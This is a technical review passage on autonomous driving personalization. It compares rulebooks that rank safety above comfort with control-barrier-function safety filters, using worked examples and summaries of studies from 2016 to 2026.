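Unlike these tests, the one in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) put passengers in a moving car. Its system adjusts the car's controller according to the user's instructions. For each instruction, participants made one trip with this system and one with the controller's default settings. When they gave direct instructions, they took over on 5.6% of trips with the personalized system and 19.4% with the default settings. For indirect instructions, the figures were 8.3% and 36.1%.

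These percentages are consistent with 36 trips per condition, which would mean two takeovers instead of seven for direct instructions and three instead of 13 for indirect ones. The reduction is large, but the default controller ignored the instructions, so someone who asked for a faster ride had an obvious reason to take over. A fairer comparison would give the comparison group a button with three fixed styles. It would also record the shortest time to collision on each trip, because a passenger who is happy with a brisk ride may not take over even when the car leaves too little room.

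## Rulebooks and safety filters: two ways to keep preference from overriding safety

Most systems that learn a user's driving style let that style change safety margins as well as comfort. For example, when a user asks for aggressive driving, Wang and colleagues lower the minimum time to collision that counts as safe. Engineers have two well-developed ways to prevent this. A rulebook ranks safety rules above comfort, so comfort only decides between plans that do equally well on safety. A safety filter leaves the planner unchanged and corrects unsafe commands just before the car carries them out.

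### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the rulebook method used for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a score for how badly a plan violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. For example, the score for a speed limit can be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. When the rules are fully ranked, the software compares two plans on the highest rule first and moves to the next rule only if the scores are tied.

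Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a road with a solid centre line, and a van has stopped 60 m ahead in the same lane. Avoiding a collision comes first, obeying traffic law second and keeping the user comfortable last.

| Plan | Shortfall from 1 m of clearance | Time across the solid line | Peak acceleration or braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: squeeze past within the lane | 0.7 m | 0 s | 0.5 m/s² |
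| B: cross the line to pass | 0 m | 3 s | 1.5 m/s² |
| C: brake late | 0 m | 0 s | 5 m/s² |
| D: brake early | 0 m | 0 s | 2 m/s² |

The first rule eliminates A, although it is the smoothest plan, and the second eliminates B. The car then chooses between C and D based on comfort, and brakes early. A user in a hurry would prefer B, but B stays eliminated however strong that preference is.

If the road is icy and both braking plans would hit the van, the car chooses B, provided the oncoming lane is clear. An absolute ban on crossing the line would leave it with no plan. On a dry road, D may leave the car waiting behind the van indefinitely, as Waymo's cars used to wait behind delivery trucks. In a similar example, Censi and colleagues rank getting past an obstacle above staying in the lane, so the car drives around it. They think regulators should decide how to order the rules that concern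 safety and liability, after a public debate.

They also suggest learning some quantities from data, such as how much clearance to leave. With the safety rules ranked highest, they write, the car can adapt "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data". This holds only for the aspects of safety that the highest-ranked rules cover. If the top rule only forbids contact, a car that learns from drivers who pass cyclists at 30 cm can do the same and still comply. The minimum clearance therefore has to be one of the top rules, and the learned value may only add to it.

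Strict ranking would also let a trivial difference in collision risk outweigh any amount of discomfort, because risk is continuous and two plans almost never tie exactly. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) solves this by giving each rule a threshold. All plans at or below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, and the next rule, which can be a user's preference, decides between them.

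In a simulated motorway merge, the rules covered, from highest to lowest priority, collisions, how hard the car behind had to brake, time headway and comfort. The simulated drivers responded promptly, late, weakly or not at all, and the software judged the first three rules by the average of the worst 5 or 10% of cases. The initial plan made the car behind brake too hard. The final plan met the first three rules and reduced the violation of the comfort rule from 0.60 to 0.40, but could not eliminate it.

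The thresholds matter as much as the order. The headway rule had a target of three seconds, but its threshold allowed an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst tenth of cases, so a gap of about one second still complied with the rule.

### Tests of ranked planning

Finding a driving plan that follows a rulebook is harder than writing the rulebook. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 requirements, with physical limits and collision avoidance at the top and acceleration limits and punctuality at the bottom. In 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, they tested the standard method, which optimises one rule at a time and holds each result fixed while optimising the next. It found no usable plan in 51.3% of the scenarios and took 4.9 seconds on average in the rest.

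Their own method took 0.38 seconds per plan, in which time a car doing 130 km/h travels almost 14 m. It rounds the violation of most rules to one of 31 levels and packs the results into a single number, in which higher-ranked rules take the more significant digits, like the 3 in 302. An ordinary solver can then minimise that number. Because of the rounding, the car may violate a higher rule slightly more than necessary to do better on a lower one, although for collisions the software uses only two levels, none and some.

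*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that gives up strict ranking to reach a more practical speed. Most of the team works for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The controller sorts its rules into four tiers (safety, law, comfort, efficiency), with weights from 100 million down to 1, and replans ten times a second. With a time limit on the solver, the median calculation took 28 milliseconds and the longest took 104.

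This is still a weighted objective, as they acknowledge, but it gives the collision rule far more weight than headway. The penalties are squared, so falling 10 m short of the desired headway adds the same penalty as a violation of just 0.001 in the collision rule, which compares squared distances in m². A bigger concern is that headway is in the lowest tier, below comfort, so the car would give up some of its following distance before it braked uncomfortably. A designer who treats the minimum time gap as a safety constraint would have to move it to the top tier.

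On 150 recorded traffic scenes, the controller complied with 16 safety and legal rules about as well as the human drivers on average (a difference of 0.04 percentage points). It did worse on some individual rules, mostly in the hardest scenes, including a 2.3-point drop for speed limits. It also relaxed its own collision rule in 2.5% of time steps. An engineer can see this in the controller's log, which, unlike a conventional score, records every rule the car relaxed and by how much.

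*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people agree with such rankings by comparing one with people's choices between pairs of simulated drives. The two agreed 80.9% of the time, which is close to the most that could be expected, since a typical individual agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time. When the researchers reordered the lower groups of rules for each scenario, agreement rose to about 86%, but they seem to have fitted the new orders to the same choices they used for scoring. The data did not allow them to include comfort, so the test does not show where people would rank it.

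They also describe a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. If so, the car followed a ranking that its engineers may never have chosen explicitly.

### Filtering the command

A control barrier function is a formula for the car's remaining safety margin. For following another car, the margin can be

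h = d − τ·v,

where d is the distance to the car ahead, v is one's own speed and τ is the minimum time gap. The margin is zero when the gap is exactly τ. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies this idea to adaptive cruise control, where the chosen speed is a goal that gives way when the gap requires it.

The filter does not wait until the margin is gone. It requires that the margin shrink no faster than α times its current size:

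1. The distance changes at the rate v_lead − v, where v_lead is the speed of the car ahead.
2. The term τ·v changes at the rate τ·a, where a is one's own acceleration.
3. The margin therefore changes at the rate (v_lead − v) − τ·a, and this must be at least −α·h.
4. Solving for a gives the highest acceleration the filter allows:

a ≤ [(v_lead − v) + α(d − τ·v)] / τ.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 50 m behind another doing 28 m/s, with τ = 1.5 s. The margin is 50 − 45 = 5 m. With α = 0.5 per second, the cap is (−2 + 2.5)/1.5 = 0.33 m/s². If a planner set to a sporty style requests 1.5 m/s², the filter reduces the request to 0.33 m/s², the closest permitted value. With α = 1 per second, the cap is 2.0 m/s² and the filter leaves the request unchanged.

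In both cases the minimum gap is 1.5 seconds. The value of α only determines how quickly the car may use up the margin above that minimum. After one second, at least 3.0 m of the original 5 m margin must remain with α = 0.5, and at least 1.8 m with α = 1. Chen and colleagues' risk threshold depended only on the current situation, whereas this condition also limits how fast the situation may get worse.

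A maker could therefore fix τ as the safety constraint and offer α as a comfort parameter. The next table shows what passengers would feel if the planner held 30 m/s until the filter intervened, assuming perfect sensors and brakes that respond instantly.

| α (per second) | Braking starts behind a car doing 20 m/s | Peak braking | Braking starts behind a stationary car | Peak braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
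| 0.5 | 65 m | 2.1 m/s² | 105 m | 6.3 m/s² |
| 1 | 55 m | 3.0 m/s² | 75 m | 8.9 m/s² |
| 2 | 50 m | 3.8 m/s² | 60 m | 11.5 m/s² |

Behind a moving car, all three values are plausible styles, from early and gentle braking to late and firm. Behind a stationary queue, only the first is safe if the brakes can deliver 8 m/s². The highest usable value is then just under 0.8, so the α of 1 at which the sporty request was allowed would be too high for a motorway where traffic can be stationary. If a wet road reduces the available braking to 4 m/s², α has to stay below about 0.25. The range of α offered to the user is therefore a safety constraint, and its upper limit has to fall as grip decreases.

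### When no option is safe

A rulebook lets the car choose the least bad plan even when every plan breaks a rule. Censi and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and moved slowly towards the car. The car was doing 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

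The braking limit created this dilemma. At 3.5 m/s² the car needs 12.9 m to stop, but at 8 m/s² it needs only 5.6 m. If a designer enters a comfortable braking rate as a physical limit, the car can be left to choose between crashes when harder braking would have avoided them. Comfort limits therefore belong at the bottom of the rulebook, where the car can violate them.

A filter, by contrast, needs at least one permitted command at every moment. The safety guarantee in *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) holds only if the formula for the margin is a valid barrier function for the vehicle, which ensures that such a command exists. In *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a simulated car with limited acceleration and braking follows another that slows down. Whether the filter can always find a permitted command depends heavily on parameters such as α, and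 adjusting them during the drive kept the car safe throughout. If a maker offers α as a style setting, the system must therefore be able to override the user's choice.

In an everyday cut-in, a car might pull in 20 m ahead at the same speed of 30 m/s. The margin is then 20 − 45 = −25 m, and with α = 0.5 the formula requires braking at 8.3 m/s². That is an emergency stop when nobody is in immediate danger, which UN Regulation 157 rules out as a reaction to a cut-in. A higher α makes the braking harsher, while α = 0.1 would require only 1.7 m/s². A filter therefore needs a separate, lower α for rebuilding a lost margin, and an emergency rule for when there is a real risk of collision.

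### Errors in measurement and prediction

Both methods depend on the car's estimates of its surroundings. In the example with the cap of 0.33 m/s², overestimating the distance by 3 m raises the cap to 1.33 m/s², and overestimating the other car's speed by 1 m/s raises it to 1.0 m/s². Engineers can subtract the likely errors before calculating the margin, but this lengthens the gap for every user.

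Unmodelled forces can also bring the car too close to the vehicle ahead. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) analyses cruise control with a minimum gap of 1.8 seconds on a road whose slope the car does not know exactly. Its result implies that a downhill slope 5% steeper than expected can leave the car up to 1.8 m short of its minimum distance with α = 0.5, or 0.9 m with α = 1. A lower α feels gentler but corrects errors more slowly.

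Another weakness is that Halder and colleagues and Hajieghrary and colleagues both assume that other vehicles will keep their present speed and direction. If a driver then changes lanes, a plan with a collision score of zero could still lead to a collision, even if the rules are ranked perfectly. The braking assumptions in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety are one way to allow for such surprises.

### What filtering feels like

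A safety filter that intervenes late can be safe but unpleasant. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters with 83 people in a racing simulator. One left the driver alone until the last possible moment and then took over completely. The other, smoother filter used a barrier function to make the smallest change that kept the car safe. People rated the smoother filter higher for comfort, satisfaction and their sense of control, and it was at least as good at preventing failures. Compared with unassisted driving, it improved safety and satisfaction without reducing comfort.

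These people were steering in a race, so the result may not apply to passengers, who give no commands for the filter to contradict and notice only the movement. Smoothness should still matter to passengers, since the abrupt filter was also less comfortable.

If the filter intervenes earlier, its corrections are milder but more frequent. A better solution is a planner that rarely needs correcting. Oh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot's planner predicts what the filter will do and acts in advance to avoid abrupt corrections.

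The same approach would suit a personalized car. If the planner is given the cap of 0.33 m/s², it can build up to that acceleration smoothly instead of repeatedly requesting 1.5 m/s² and having the filter reduce it. The user would get the briskest ride the constraint allows, with fewer jolts.

### Learned and personalized planners

Because an end-to-end driver is a single model, it may have no separate setting for following distance or comfort. *StyleDrive* cites this integration as one reason researchers have done little to personalize such systems. Liu and colleagues overcame this obstacle with a style slider, but it also changes safety margins.

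Learned driving systems need an outside check. The system in *SafeDrive* (2026) reasons explicitly about possible collisions but still collided in 61 of 12,146 test cases, about one in 200. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, finds that most published systems improve benchmark results without offering formal guarantees. It predicts that practical systems will need a layer that monitors or constrains the learned planner.

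A filter is easier to add to a learned driver than a rulebook is, because it needs only the final command and a measurement of the surroundings. A rulebook needs several plans to choose from, and some learned drivers produce just one. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) deliberately paired its filter with a poorly trained driving program, and concludes that the filter could protect planners that have no guarantees of their own. The measurement should come from a separate system. If the filter relies on the same network as the driver and that network misses a cyclist, the filter will let the dangerous command through.

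The system closest to a personalized car with a fixed limit comes from *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested it in simulation. The system learns how much a passenger cares about speed, gentle acceleration and avoiding motion sickness, but keeps the weight on collision risk fixed. As the lorry example at the start showed, a fixed weight alone would not stop a strong preference for speed from increasing the risk of a collision, so a separate safety supervisor checks each planned path and changes the command if necessary.

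The researchers combined three simulated passenger profiles with three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. The passengers' average emotion score improved in seven of the nine combinations, and the full system had no collisions. The supervisor intervened in 1.621% of the frames during learning, which would be almost a minute per hour of driving. That rate is modest, but whether real passengers would mind depends on how abrupt the interventions are, and this can't be tested with simulated passengers.

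Evidence from cars on the road is thin. In 2019, nuTonomy's production code for Level 4 driving in a limited area contained about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Torc's controller is a research prototype, and the company states that the research does not describe any production system. No carmaker seems to have published details of a car on sale in which a rulebook or a barrier function limits the driving style a user chooses. Adaptive cruise control would be the easiest place to start, because it already measures the distance and both speeds and has a button for style.
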